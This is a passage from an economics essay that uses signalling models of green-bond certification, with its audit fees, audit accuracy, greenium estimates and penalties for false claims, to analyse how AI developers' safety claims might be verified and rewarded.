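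Mysliveček concludes that some competition between certifiers helps, but too much does harm. In this example, competition helps by lowering the fee from the 40 that a profit-seeking monopolist would charge, but does harm once it pushes the fee below 13.5. Henide has a similar worry about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for a green bond label, which aimed to make verification simpler and cheaper. Unless audits improve at the same time, a lower fee also means a greenwasher loses less money if it applies for a certificate and fails.

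### A weak audit at a high price

*Green lemons* does not point out how little accuracy the condition requires. Suppose the audit catches only one false claim in twenty, so that *q* is 0.05. A fee between 9.5 and 10 still separates the two types. A liar would have a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10, which is worth 9.5 on average, so it would expect to lose money at any higher fee. Investors could therefore trust the certificate completely, even though the audit would miss most false claims.

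Here the price of the certificate is almost the only thing that deters false claims, because the fee takes away the gain from lying. A buyer who sees that certified products are better should therefore hesitate to attribute this to the auditor's skill. The fee also takes away nearly all the gain from honesty. At a fee of 9.5, a green issuer keeps 90.5, barely more than a non-green one, so almost nobody would make a project greener to get the label.

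High fees are also less useful when some sellers are sincerely wrong about their own product, as AI developers may be. Imagine 100 developers, each 90 per cent sure that its system is as safe as it claims, and suppose 90 of them are right. The audit catches half of the 10 unsafe systems. If buyers treat uncertified systems as unsafe and pay 90 for them, every developer applies at any fee up to 9, because each expects to pass. Of the 95 certified systems, 5 are unsafe. A fee of 5 would deter deliberate liars but not these developers, who believe their own claims. Only a more accurate audit would catch more of the unsafe systems.

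A weak audit also needs a very precisely chosen fee. With *q* = 0.05 and a fee of 9.5, separation holds only if the premium is between 9.5 and 10. Lying becomes profitable if the premium rises to 11, and green issuers stop applying if it falls to 9. With *q* = 0.5 and a fee of 6, separation holds for any premium between 6 and 12. Henide warns that the greenium changes over time, and wonders whether a stable fee might cause swings in green issuance over the economic cycle.

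A regulator must also decide whether to charge everyone the same fee. Henide raises this question without settling it, but the condition implies that a flat fee works only for some sizes of bond. Suppose that the premium is worth 0.1 per cent of a bond's value and that the audit catches half of false claims. A flat fee of $100,000 then works for bonds of between $100 million and $200 million. For smaller green issuers, the fee is more than the premium, while larger non-green issuers can still expect to profit from a false claim. AI developers vary at least as much in size. A fee high enough to deter a leading developer from making a false claim could exclude a start-up, so it would make sense to link the fee to what the developer stands to gain.

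Besides the audit fee, *Administrative and Market Frictions* (2026) counts the paperwork and reporting a label requires, and expects these burdens to be heaviest where administrative capacity is weak. If both types pay these costs, the costs add to *F*. Costs that fall only on issuers that honour their pledge are more damaging, because they reduce the upper limit on the fee without changing the lower limit. If honouring the pledge costs 3 and *q* is 0.5, the fee must lie between 5 and 7. If honouring it costs 7, as in the earlier example of green issuers abandoning the label, no fee separates the types.

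Costs that fall mainly on greenwashers can help separate them from green firms. *A Signaling Game for Green Bonds* (Alex, 2025) assumes that a non-green firm pays more for a green label than a green firm does, much as less able workers in Spence's model find a degree harder to earn. Even so, the model has equilibria in which both types buy the label, only green firms do, or neither does. If investors have all the market power, no firm buys it, presumably because investors would keep the benefit and leave firms with the cost. A government that could dictate terms to an AI developer might face the same problem if it asked for an expensive audit and offered nothing in return.

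### When honest sellers gain

With a free label, a green issuer gets the pooled price, *G* − *pV*. When audits separate the types, it keeps *G* − *F*, so it gains from separation only if *F* is below *pV*. *Green lemons* does not make this comparison. But the fee must be at least (1 − *q*)*V* to deter liars. Both conditions can hold only if *q* is greater than 1 − *p*.

In the running example, a paid audit separates the two types and leaves green issuers better off than under the free label only if it catches more than 60 per cent of false claims and the fee is below 4. An audit that catches half can separate the types at a fee of 5, but green issuers then keep 95, down from 96 under the free label, and non-green issuers drop from 96 to 90. Investors break even in both cases. Only the auditors gain, collecting 300 in fees for every 100 bonds.

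Other models of certification show the same problem. *Imperfect Certification under Cournot Duopoly* (Grover and Bansal, 2015) describes earlier work by Charles Mason in which both green and polluting firms earn less when certification separates them than when buyers have no information.

Green issuers may buy the audits anyway. If investors expect every green bond to have a certificate, a bond without one sells at 90, so a green issuer gains by paying 5 to sell at 100. If investors expect no certificates, every bond sells at 96, and nobody would pay 5 to gain 4. Both situations are equilibria at any fee between 5 and 10. Henide lists only the one with audits, but a regulator who offered audits for 5 could get no customers. *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* (Autor, 2016) draws a related lesson from Spence's example of degrees: a free market can produce too much information,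 because information can cost more to reveal than it is worth.

Whether a careful AI developer should support an audit therefore depends partly on how common it believes false safety claims are. If it believes one rival in ten makes them, it loses little from being pooled with them, so the audit would have to catch more than 90 per cent of false claims and cost less than a tenth of the premium. If it believes seven in ten do, an audit that catches 31 per cent could be worth having. Developers that make false claims should oppose audits in either case, but careful developers may also have reason to oppose a particular scheme, so opposition to it is poor evidence that a developer is making false claims.

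Careful developers might also prefer an audit that isn't very reliable. In the table, green issuers do best when the audit is free and half the liars pass, because they keep 97.5. A free audit raises the price of certified bonds above 96 as long as it catches any liars. Buyers who want to rely on a certificate would choose the fee of 5, at which every certified bond is green. An honest industry could therefore campaign for cheap, modestly accurate audits that serve its customers badly.

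These calculations assume that a developer without an audit can still sell at the pooled price of 96. If a scandal led buyers to disbelieve every safety claim, the price would fall to 90 and a careful developer would gain from any audit with a fee below 10. Audits can also bring good products back to the market when the pooled price is too low for their developers to sell. A developer that values holding its safe model back at 97 won't release it for 96, but it will if an accurate audit costs 2, because it then keeps 98. In that case, the audit moves money from one seller to another and also enables a sale that leaves neither the buyer nor the developer worse off.

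### Fees and the cost of accuracy

"Costly to audit" can mean that the applicant pays a high fee, or that the auditor needs a lot of staff, time and access to reach a given accuracy. Henide's game concerns the fee and treats accuracy as a separate number, as though a regulator could choose any combination of the two. If applicants' fees have to cover the auditor's work, the regulator has less freedom to set the fee and the accuracy separately.

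The costs in the next table are invented, but they show the difficulty. The premium is still 10.

| Accuracy (*q*) | Cost of the work | Fees that would separate | Result if the fee equals the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 7 to 10 | Every issuer applies, and most liars pass |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 to 10 | Only green issuers apply |
| 0.8 | 12 | 2 to 10 | No issuer applies |

A surcharge of 5 on the cheapest audit would be enough to separate the types, although the extra money would not pay for any extra checking. The best audit would separate them at almost any fee, but not at the 12 needed to cover its cost, because a green issuer would gain only 10. When accurate audits cost more than the premium, even honest sellers won't choose to pay for one, and the market goes back to unaudited labels unless somebody else contributes. A subsidy of 10 per audit would bring the fee down to 2 and leave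 green issuers with 98, at a public cost of 600 for every 100 bonds.

Whether an audit is worth its fee depends on who gets hurt by a false claim. The premium measures only what the seller gains from being believed. It leaves out harm to people outside the sale, which for a dangerous AI system could be much greater than the premium. Society might then want an audit that costs 12, or 1,200, even though no developer would buy it.

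A government could also forbid the sale of uncertified systems. Honest and dishonest developers would then both pay a great deal for a certificate, because they would earn nothing without one. If a certified system sells at 100, a certificate is worth 100 to either type. If the audit catches half of false claims (*q* = 0.5), the fee would have to be at least 50 to deter them. For a fee of 5 to deter them, the audit would have to catch 95 per cent. A compulsory certificate therefore needs a much better audit than an optional one, or a penalty for false claims.

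Subsidising an inaccurate audit can do harm. Grover and Bansal model a green firm and a polluting one, each of which decides whether to take a test and then how much to produce. In one of their examples, the green firm passes half the time and the polluter a fifth of the time. Only the green firm applies if the fee is at least 2.11 and not too high for it to pay, but both may apply if the fee is below 1.34. A government that subsidised the test to encourage honest firms could therefore encourage the polluter to apply too.

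With only two sellers, separation can also be easier than Henide's condition suggests. Grover and Bansal find that if the green firm is nearly certain to pass, the polluter avoids even a free test, because it faces less direct competition and earns more when buyers can tell the two products apart. *Imperfect certification in a Bertrand duopoly* (2019) also finds that a free, imperfect test can separate two firms that compete on price. Henide's issuers are too numerous for any one to affect the market this way.

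Only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems, so the two-firm models may describe them better than Henide's model of many issuers. One developer might sell a cheaper system with fewer restrictions and leave the safety certificate to a rival. This would be less likely if selling without a certificate led to lawsuits or a ban, which the two-firm models leave out.

### Optional certification in China

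China has a large green bond market in which issuers can choose whether to pay for outside certification. If investors offer too small a premium, even sincere issuers will decline. Suppose that *V* is 3 and an audit that catches half of false claims costs 5. Nobody applies. The government can change this by adding a reward, *S*, for every issuer that obtains a certificate. A certificate is then worth *V* + *S*, and the condition becomes

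(1 − *q*)(*V* + *S*) ≤ *F* ≤ *V* + *S*.

With these numbers, the reward must be between 2 and 7. If it is smaller, green issuers still won't apply, and if it is larger, greenwashers will. In signalling models of the Chinese market, too, certification can separate honest issuers from greenwashers only if issuers have a reason to seek it and the reward stays within a certain range. The suggested rewards include tax relief, subsidies and faster official approval.

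Henide wants everyone who uses the green label to pay for an audit, and worries mostly about setting the fee so low that greenwashers apply. In China, the more basic problem is getting honest issuers to apply at all. Both approaches use the same inequality, but Henide's regulator adjusts the fee, while the Chinese government would adjust the reward.

A reward for the label alone does not help separate true claims from false ones, since greenwashers can collect it without facing an audit. *The Price of Trust* (Dryden and Pulieri, 2025) cites research suggesting that Chinese subsidies and tax exemptions for green activity unintentionally encouraged greenwashing, with issuers often diverting green bond money to general working capital. It also cites an estimate that about half of China's green bonds may not meet international standards.

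Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2023) study certifiers rather than issuers in *Effectivenes of incentive constraint policies in enhancing green bond credit rating*. They ask which mix of rewards and constraints stops certifiers from inflating their verdicts. They use a Stackelberg game, in which some players move first and the others respond. The players are China's securities regulator, local governments, green certifiers and credit rating agencies. In this game *q* depends on how the certifiers choose to behave, whereas the signalling models treat it as a given property of the audit.

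Investors seem to distinguish certified bonds from the rest. Dryden and Pulieri studied 2,753 Asian green bonds issued between 2014 and 2024 and found that certified bonds had yields about 0.12 percentage points below those of comparable ordinary bonds. Borrowing at the lower yield would save an issuer about $120,000 a year on a $100 million bond. Self-labelled bonds had higher yields than ordinary ones, particularly in China.

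That penalty is larger than Henide's game would predict, because an uncertified label should at worst be worthless. If investors pay less for a bond because it has one, the issuer should drop the label unless it brings another benefit, such as a subsidy. The penalty may instead arise because companies that skip certification are riskier borrowers in ways the comparison did not capture.

Share prices follow a similar pattern. *The real impacts of third-party certification on green bond* examines Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022 and finds that their shares did well after they issued certified green bonds, while the reaction to uncertified issues was insignificant or negative.

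The evidence is mixed on whether certified issuers deserve this trust. The same work concludes that certification led companies to take sustainability more seriously and improved their environmental performance. But Sun and Hao (2025), in *Green bonds and corporate environmental performance*, studied Chinese listed companies over almost the same years and found that issuing green bonds went with better environmental scores, while certification added nothing. Certified issuers reported more spending on research and development but did not produce more green patents. Sun and Hao interpret this as a sign that the issuers had inflated their spending figures. The pattern was strongest among companies that faced little regulation and depended heavily on outside finance.

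*Greenium of green securitization* studies Chinese green asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from a pool of loans or other assets) issued from 2016 to 2022. Certification lowered financing costs through what it signalled before the sale, but not by improving incentives afterwards. This fits Henide's game, in which the certificate only separates issuers that are already green from those that are not. The effect was also weaker for issuers that were opaque or more likely to default. Investors know least about these issuers and so have the most need for certification, but it seems to have helped them less in these cases.

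## The reward: what buyers pay for a green label and for a safety claim

So far we have assumed that buyers pay 100 for a green bond and 90 for any other. But a green bond and an ordinary one from the same issuer repay the same cash, so the premium needs explaining. Without it, a false label would earn nothing and honest issuers would have no use for an audit. Some investors accept a lower return because they like owning green bonds. Others may pay more out of self-interest, and that motive carries over more easily to AI, since a hospital is unlikely to pay extra for a safe system just because it likes owning one.

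### Paying for green without caring about it

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Green Bond Pricing and Greenwashing under Asymmetric Information*, Gao and Schmittmann (2022) assume that investors care only about money. In their model, green firms emit no carbon and polluters emit varying amounts. Each firm knows its own emissions, but investors don't. Each firm borrows once, through either a green bond or an ordinary one, and the government may then introduce a carbon tax. Green firms wouldn't owe the tax, but it could bankrupt a heavy polluter, whose investors would then lose part of their money.

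Suppose an investor lends 100 to a heavy polluter at 5 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a tax that would cost the investor 5. The expected return is 4.5, so the investor would do just as well lending at 4.5 per cent to a firm that is sure to repay. A label that steers investors towards such firms is worth half a percentage point even to an investor who doesn't care about the climate.

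This premium exists only under three conditions. Investors must be unable to see emissions, or they would not need the label. The tax must also be uncertain, because polluters are as safe as green firms if everybody knows it will never come, and the heaviest polluters foresee their bankruptcy and don't borrow if everybody knows it will. Finally, pretending to be green must cost polluters something, or they would all do it, as in Henide's game with free labels.

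### Which polluters greenwash

Any firm that issues a green bond pays a lower interest rate but has to cover extra paperwork and reviews. A polluter also faces a cost of pretending, such as lawsuits and bad publicity if somebody exposes it. Gao and Schmittmann assume that this cost is higher for dirtier firms, because a heavy polluter finds it harder to pass as green than a light one. For a firm with emissions *e*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost is −*σ* ln(1 − *e*). A polluter greenwashes if the interest it saves is more than both costs together, which is true of every polluter with emissions below

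1 − exp(−(*r*<sub>b</sub> − *r*<sub>g</sub> − *C*)/*σ*).

Here *r*<sub>b</sub> is the interest rate on ordinary bonds, *r*<sub>g</sub> is the rate on green bonds, and *C* is the extra cost of issuing a green bond. The premium is *r*<sub>b</sub> − *r*<sub>g</sub>. The strength of regulation is *σ*, and a higher *σ* makes pretending more expensive for every polluter. The model spreads polluters evenly over the scale, so the cut-off is also the share of polluters that greenwash.

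If ordinary bonds pay 5 per cent, green bonds pay 4.7 per cent and *C* is 0.1 percentage points, a greenwasher gains 0.2 points before the cost of pretending. The table shows the share of polluters that greenwash under weak regulation (*σ* = 0.4) and strong regulation (*σ* = 2).

| | Weak regulation | Strong regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Premium of 0.3 points | 39% | 10% |
| Premium of 0.5 points | 63% | 18% |
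| Premium of 0.3 points, and a subsidy that covers *C* | 53% | 14% |

A larger premium or a subsidy for green bonds draws in more greenwashers. Japan and Singapore offer such subsidies, and Gao and Schmittmann recommend combining them with strict screening and disclosure. Using the figures in the first row, in a market of 60 green firms and 40 polluters, about 21 per cent of green bonds are false under weak regulation and 6 per cent under strong regulation.

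The table holds the premium fixed, but in the full model the premium depends on which firms issue which bonds. Strong regulation sends the less dirty polluters back to ordinary bonds. If the tax is low enough for these firms to survive it, ordinary bonds become safer on average and the premium shrinks, which discourages greenwashing further. In the example, the premium falls from 0.3 points to about 0.19, and 4 per cent of polluters greenwash instead of 10 per cent.

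If the tax is low, the premium is small and there is little greenwashing. The effect of a high tax is uncertain, because a high tax also bankrupts some greenwashers, and green bonds are then no longer safe.

Companies may invest less in green projects when investors care more about the environment. Chen (2023), in *Talk or Walk the Talk?*, models companies that can easily manipulate what they disclose. When investors value green results more, more companies greenwash, and investors trust disclosures less and reward them less.

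Heavy polluters have to spend more to pass as green, but it is doubtful that dangerous AI developers have to spend more to pass as safe. Investors can see that a coal company burns coal, so it has to work hard to look green. A dangerous AI system may look much like a safe one from outside, and its developer could copy a careful rival's safety framework almost word for word. In Gao and Schmittmann's model the greenwashers are the cleanest of the polluters, but the most dangerous AI developers could be just as likely to make false claims as slightly careless ones.

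### How many buyers have to care

In the signalling game by Alex, the possible outcomes depend on the kind of investor. The main version has a green investor, who prefers a clean environment and dislikes being fooled by a false label. With this investor, all the outcomes described earlier are possible, from both types of firm buying the label to neither buying it. Considerably fewer are possible when the investor is neutral, with no such preference, or when the firm does not know which kind of investor it faces.

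Not every investor has to be green, however. All the original outcomes remain when a green investor and a neutral one decide in turn whether to buy the bond. But allowing side payments makes every outcome with a label unstable. One likely reason is that the cost of a label is lost to both sides, so they can do better by skipping the label and sharing the saving.

The running example suggests why no firm buys a label when investors have all the market power. An issuer pays 5 for a label in the hope of selling at 100. A dominant investor can then offer only 90, and the issuer has no other buyer. An issuer that expects this won't buy the label, so a dominant investor that wants labels has to commit in advance to paying for them.

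### What the label earns

Economists measure the greenium as a gap in yield, the yearly return an investor gets at the bond's current price. They count it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. One basis point on a $100 million bond is worth $10,000 a year.

The cleanest test compares two bonds from one borrower that differ only in the label. *Environmental score and bond pricing*, a January 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Fornari, Pianeselli and Zaghini, cites research on such a pair from the German government. The green bond yielded about 2 basis points less at issue, and the gap jumped around the July 2021 floods in central Europe. The threat of a carbon tax can't explain this gap, because the same borrower repays both bonds. Gao and Schmittmann acknowledge that their model doesn't cover such pairs, and suggest using them to isolate investors' preference for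 green bonds.

Studies of many such pairs also find small gaps. Fricke and Meinerding (2025), in *Who pays for financing the green transition and why?*, put the average at 3 basis points. They used confidential data on who owns the bonds to see who pays it. Investment funds hold more green bonds than ordinary ones across the matched sample, which fits a taste for green among their clients. Banks also pay much of the greenium, even though they hold fewer green bonds than ordinary ones, because they happen to favour bonds with a large greenium, often new or small issues from other financial firms. Even a same-issuer gap therefore reflects more than taste.

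Pietsch and Salakhova (2025), in *Pricing of Green Bonds*, matched 457 euro-area green bonds with ordinary bonds from the same issuers and found that the green bonds yielded an average of 3.7 basis points less between 2016 and 2023. This premium was negligible before 2020, grew until early 2022 and then faded. Much of this pattern came from private individuals, who bought many green bonds in 2020 but became less keen on them when interest rates rose. The premium on bonds they held was 6.4 basis points. Pietsch and Salakhova also cite research in which most such investors favoured bonds with a green label but were not very sensitive to the bonds' environmental impact. Such buyers sustain a premium without giving issuers much reason to improve that impact.

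More recent studies found that the greenium had shrunk or reversed. Wollny, Derwall and colleagues (2025), in *The Reversal of the Green Bond Premium*, compared 1,349 corporate green bonds with ordinary bonds from the same issuers. The green bonds yielded 3 to 4 basis points less from 2020 to 2022, but 1.5 more in 2023 and 4.7 more in 2024. Wollny and colleagues attribute the reversal to a backlash against sustainable investing. But the median gap was below 1 basis point in every year, so the averages reflect large gaps on a minority of bonds rather than a market-wide change. *Investigating commonly-cited factors of the greenium*, by analysts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, still found a greenium of 4 basis points in 2025 data, smaller than in earlier years.

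Results also depend on how researchers choose and match bonds. Pietsch and Salakhova list several studies that found no greenium, including Flammer's work on companies worldwide and an analysis of US municipal bonds by David Larcker and Edward Watts. *The Economics of the Greenium* (Lau, Sze and colleagues, 2022) found an average greenium of just over 1 basis point, with wide variation that it links to the risk of greenwashing. *The Green Bond Premium* (Bauckloh and Kirsch, 2026) estimated the greenium in more than 500,000 ways, each a different combination of common research choices. The average was 2.59 basis points, and most of the variation came from the type of issuer and the matching method.

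### Premiums for the issuer

The estimates are much larger when researchers compare bonds from different issuers. Fornari and colleagues matched 2,589 green bonds, issued around the world between 2014 and 2023, with 12,103 ordinary bonds of the same year, currency, country and industry and with similar size, maturity and credit rating. They compared yields at issue, which determine what the borrower pays. Green bonds yielded 16 basis points less than comparable ordinary bonds when the issuer had no published environmental score, and 27 basis points less (about a ninth of the average yield in the sample) when it had one. The gap rose to about 33 basis points for issuers with scores in the top third, while a middling or poor score added nothing to the 16-point gap found without a score.

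Premiums of this size could partly reflect the effect Gao and Schmittmann predict. If investors learn something about the whole company from a green label, the yield on all its bonds falls, so comparing two bonds from the same issuer misses the effect. Comparing bonds from different issuers can capture it, but can also pick up differences unrelated to the label. After 2020, green bonds yielded over 100 basis points less than ordinary ones before matching, so matching has to remove a large part of that gap and may not remove everything unrelated to the label.

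*Green Bonds: Commitment to Sustainability under Asymmetric Information* (Schneider, 2025) gives more direct evidence that investors learn about the company. The paper finds that when a company announces a green bond, its share price rises and the yields on its existing bonds fall, especially on those with many years left to run. The existing bonds have no green label, so a preference for labelled bonds can't explain the fall. The company's value also becomes less sensitive to public concern about climate change, as one would expect if investors now thought it less exposed to a carbon tax.

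A green label can benefit a company even when the labelled bond sells for no more than an ordinary one. *Why Do Firms Issue Green Bonds?* suggests that managers issue green bonds to show shareholders that their climate-friendly projects are profitable, and that they have more reason to do so when their pay depends on the share price. This might explain why companies still issue green bonds after the price premium on them has shrunk or reversed.

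The risk explanation also implies that a label should be worth most for borrowers that might fail. Dryden and Pulieri found this pattern in Asia. Certified bonds had no greenium among the lowest-yielding issuers, which are the safest, but among risky issuers they yielded over 100 basis points less than ordinary bonds. Investors who simply preferred green bonds would have no obvious reason to pay so much more when the borrower is risky.

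These figures allow a rough check on Henide's audit fee. On a ten-year bond for $100 million, a greenium of 3.7 basis points saves the issuer about $370,000 over the life of the bond. Lau and colleagues cite estimates that the label costs between $10,000 and $100,000. Even if the audit fee is the full $100,000, it deters greenwashers only if the audit catches at least 73 per cent of false claims. With a greenium of 16 basis points, the saving is $1.6 million and the audit has to catch 94 per cent. With a greenium of 1 basis point, a $100,000 label uses up the saving. Unless reviewers are very accurate, their fees look too low to deter much greenwashing, except when the greenium is so small that the label is hardly worth having.

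### Certification or later reporting

Investors seem to pay slightly more for a label that somebody has checked. Fornari and colleagues found that certification raised the greenium from 16 to 25 basis points for issuers without an environmental score. Pietsch and Salakhova found a greenium of 4.1 basis points for bonds with an external review, only slightly above their overall average, and they warn that their sample of weaker green bonds is unbalanced. In Asia, Dryden and Pulieri found a greenium of 12 basis points for certified bonds, but bonds that met the same standard without a certificate had yields statistically no different from those of ordinary bonds.

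A certificate issued before the sale may matter less than a commitment to report afterwards. *How to Mitigate Greenwashing Concerns?* (Wang, 2022), a preliminary draft, compares two ways for a company to show that its bonds are green. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit, certifies bonds against a detailed list of green activities and requires a check on how the issuer spends the money. For most of the period studied, it let issuers report privately to their bondholders. The Luxembourg Green Exchange has looser definitions and doesn't require a later check, but issuers must publish their reports on its website. Either body can withdraw its recognition from issuers that break its rules.

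Among 698 corporate green bonds issued between 2013 and 2020, those that were certified or listed on the exchange had a greenium of 13 to 17 basis points, or 7 in a more closely matched sample. Most of this came from the bonds on the exchange. Certified bonds had no larger a greenium than other green bonds, even though their issuers' emissions fell the most relative to the size of their business. Investors apparently paid for information they could read themselves.

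Issuers could also lose the reward later. Recognised bonds were easier to trade than other green bonds if the issuer reported thoroughly after the sale. If the issuer reported poorly, they were harder to trade than unrecognised bonds whose issuers reported just as poorly. An issuer that makes a prominent promise and then reports poorly seems to do worse than one that never made the promise.

AI developers publish most of their safety claims at release, when buyers know least about how a system behaves in use. If AI customers think like these bond investors, a developer could gain more by committing to report failures and misuse over the following year than by adding another certificate at launch.

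### What safety assurance is worth to a customer

The carbon tax has a fairly close counterpart in AI. A hospital that builds its records system around a model risks having a regulator restrict the model, or a serious failure force the developer to withdraw it. Suppose switching to another model would cost the hospital 40, and the chance of having to switch is 5 per cent with an unsafe model and zero with a safe one. The hospital should pay up to 2 more for a model it knows to be safe, even if it does not care about AI safety as such.

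Part of this reward depends on uncertainty about the law. If it were certain that no restrictions were coming, the hospital would pay only to avoid failures. If strict rules were certain to take effect next month, developers of unsafe models would have little reason to launch them, and customers would have less need to tell safe models from unsafe ones. Voluntary safety claims should therefore earn the most while regulation is possible but unsettled.

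To measure a safety premium the way bond economists measure the greenium, a developer would have to sell two copies of the same model to the same customers at the same time, one with a safety certificate and one without. Even comparing Claude Fable with Claude Mythos would not work, because what customers pay would also reflect who is allowed to buy Mythos. Any safety premium is therefore much harder to measure than the greenium.

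The premium for a safety claim might even be negative for some customers. A bond investor loses nothing when the issuer builds a wind farm, but an AI user loses something whenever a safeguard blocks a harmless request. A security firm that tests its clients' networks, for example, may value assurance at 2 but lose 3 when the model refuses its requests, and would then pay more for the version with fewer safeguards.

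"Safe" also covers several things that customers value very differently. The hospital has a strong reason to pay for assurance that a model won't leak records or invent a dosage, but much less reason to pay for assurance that it can't help a stranger make a biological weapon. A developer could call its product "safe" and earn a premium for the first kind of safety, and that premium might give it no reason to work on the second.

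Insurers resemble Gao and Schmittmann's investors more closely than most customers do, since they don't value safety for its own sake but lose money when something goes wrong. If good evidence of safety reduces the amount an insurer expects to pay in claims by 3 a year, the insurer can offer the developer a discount of up to 3. But it will only pay for evidence about losses it covers. If a policy excludes catastrophes or caps the payout, the insurer has little reason to care how likely catastrophes are.

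Shareholders could reward an AI developer as they reward green bond issuers, by valuing the company more highly if they think it is less likely to face a ban or a ruinous lawsuit. This reward would be hard to separate from shareholders' reactions to other news. A company often announces a green bond on its own, but Anthropic described the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in the same announcement as the model, so any rise in the company's value that day might have been due to the model's abilities.

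### Harm to people outside the sale

The worst harms from AI may fall on people who never bought it. Suppose an unsafe system does 30 more harm on average than a safe one, with 4 of this falling on the customer and 26 on other people. The customer will pay at most 4 more for a safe system. A perfect audit that costs 6 would be well worth it for society, but the developer who paid for it would earn back at most 4.

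Gao and Schmittmann's model avoids this problem because investors bear the loss when a carbon tax bankrupts a polluter. They set the interest rate beforehand, so they can charge for the risk. The victims of an AI-assisted attack have no contract with the developer, so they can't charge it for the danger. The objection therefore seems right about ordinary customers, and it is strongest for the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks cover.

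Liability can make the price reflect some of the harm to others. If courts made customers pay for half of that harm, the premium in the example would rise from 4 to 17, and developers could afford the audit. The reward for a false claim would rise just as much. If the audit caught only half of false claims, the fee needed to deter liars would rise from 2 to 8.5, which is more than the audit costs. Making developers liable for their own false claims instead raises the cost of pretending, like a higher *σ* in Gao and Schmittmann's cut-off. Neither kind of liability works well for a disaster so large that it would bankrupt whoever had to pay for it.

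A public purchaser is the only customer with a clear reason to count harm to strangers, because it serves them. In the example, a government department could justify paying up to 30 more for a safe system. But like any dominant buyer, it would have to commit to that premium before developers decide whether to pay for the audit.

### Rewards from regulators and reputation

Even if customers paid only a small premium for safety claims, developers would still have a motive for safety-washing, because they also address other audiences. Gao and Schmittmann make the same point about green bonds, which may impress regulators, employees and suppliers as well as investors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on Californian and EU rules, so it seems to be meant for regulators at least as much as for customers.

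Regulators don't bid, so pooling affects them differently. The pooled price of a bond falls gradually as false claims become more common, but a regulator that can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones has to allow them all or forbid them all. Suppose that allowing a safe system benefits the public by 10 units and allowing an unsafe one harms it by 30. The average benefit of allowing every system is then zero when a quarter of them are unsafe. If a fifth are unsafe, it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the regulator allows them all. If two fifths are unsafe, as in the running example, it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so the regulator forbids them all.

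This changes how much an honest developer would pay to prove its claims. While fewer than a quarter of systems are unsafe, the regulator lets every developer sell, so proof earns nothing from the regulator. Once the share passes a quarter, the regulator bans sales, and proof is worth the developer's entire business if the regulator exempts systems with good evidence. A careful developer that waits until then may be banned before accurate audits can be developed.

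Lighter regulation is a more gradual reward. A regulator might inspect developers with a good safety record less often, which saves them money and time. A careless developer gains more from this than a careful one, because inspectors are more likely to find problems with its systems. Regulators would therefore need a more accurate audit before granting this reward than they would for one worth the same to every developer.

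Reputation may matter more to developers than any of these rewards, particularly in recruiting researchers who care about safety. Employees can see things that customers can't, such as whether a safety team has the computing power it needs. A new researcher might discover within a month that a claim is false, even if customers would have believed it for years, but the public will learn of it only if the researcher is free to speak.

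## Penalties for false claims

Honest and dishonest sellers pay the same audit fee, but a penalty for false claims falls mainly on liars. Henide therefore recommends a penalty as a supplement to the fee and calls it "asymmetric deterrence". Unlike a higher fee, a higher penalty doesn't discourage green issuers, as long as audits never fail a true claim. Henide gives no formula for the penalty, but adding one to the game is easy.

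### When lying stops paying

Let *L* be what a seller loses, beyond the premium, when an audit exposes its false claim. This could be a fine, damages or lost business. A non-green issuer that claims the label now keeps, on average,

*B* + (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* − *F*.

It can have *B* by staying silent, so lying doesn't pay if

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* ≤ *F*.

In the running example, *V* is 10. If the audit is free and catches half of false claims, *L* must be at least 10. If it catches one in ten, *L* must be at least 90, and if it catches one in a hundred, *L* must be at least 990.

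With a free audit and a penalty of 10, a green issuer keeps the full 100, whereas a fee of 5 deterred the same liars but left it with 95. The penalty also preserves the reward for turning a non-green project into a green one, while a high fee reduces that reward. Nobody pays the penalty in this equilibrium, because no non-green issuer claims the label.

Even a small penalty can make an audit worthwhile for honest issuers. If the audit catches half of false claims, a penalty of 4 lowers the minimum fee from 5 to 3. Green issuers then keep 97, compared with 96 under the free label.

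Penalties can also save money on audits. The chance of exposure, *q*, is the chance that an auditor checks a false claim multiplied by the chance that the auditor then detects it. If auditors check only one bond in five and catch half the false claims they check, *q* is 0.1, and a penalty of 90 is still enough. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a small chance of a heavy punishment can deter as well as a large chance of a light one, and costs less to enforce.

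The penalty has to fall on whoever gains from the lie. Henide criticises the European Commission's 2021 proposal for a green bond label for setting fines of €20,000 to €200,000 for outside reviewers that broke the rules, but no clear penalty for issuers that mislabelled their bonds. Such fines might make reviewers more careful, which would raise *q*, but they leave the issuer's *L* at zero.

### Honest sellers that fail the audit

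Henide assumes that a true claim always passes. Suppose instead that the audit wrongly fails a true claim with probability *e*, and that the issuer then sells at *B* and pays the penalty like any liar. An honest issuer claims the label only if

(1 − *e*)*V* − *eL* ≥ *F*.

With a free audit that fails one true claim in ten, honest issuers take part only if the penalty is 90 or less. If the audit catches half of false claims, any penalty from 10 to 90 separates honest issuers from dishonest ones. If it catches only one in ten, the penalty has to be exactly 90, because investors learn nothing from an audit that fails true and false claims equally often. Some penalty will always work if the audit fails false claims more often than true ones (*q* > *e*).

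Honest issuers do best when the penalty is at the bottom of the range. With *e* at 0.1 and a penalty of 10, an honest issuer has a one in ten chance of losing 20 (the premium and the penalty), so it keeps 98 on average. With a penalty of 80, it keeps 91. When false alarms occur, a heavy penalty therefore costs honest issuers money, much as a high fee does.

The smallest penalty that deters liars costs an honest issuer *eV*/*q* on average. Checking fewer bonds lowers *e* and *q* in proportion, so Becker's saving does not change this average, but it concentrates the loss on fewer issuers. If auditors check one bond in five, only 2 honest issuers in 100 suffer a false alarm, but each loses 100, ten times the premium. Henide's issuers would not mind because they care only about averages, but a small company might well decide that the label isn't worth the risk.

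These calculations assume that investors pay 90 for a bond that fails the audit. If they treat a failure as the auditor's mistake and still pay 100, as in De and Nabar's model, a fee alone cannot separate honest issuers from liars. A penalty still can, because a liar that fails must pay it regardless of what investors believe. The penalty must then be at least *V*/*q*, or 20 if the audit catches half of false claims. Honest issuers still apply if the penalty is no more than *V*/*e*, which is 100 when *e* is 0.1.

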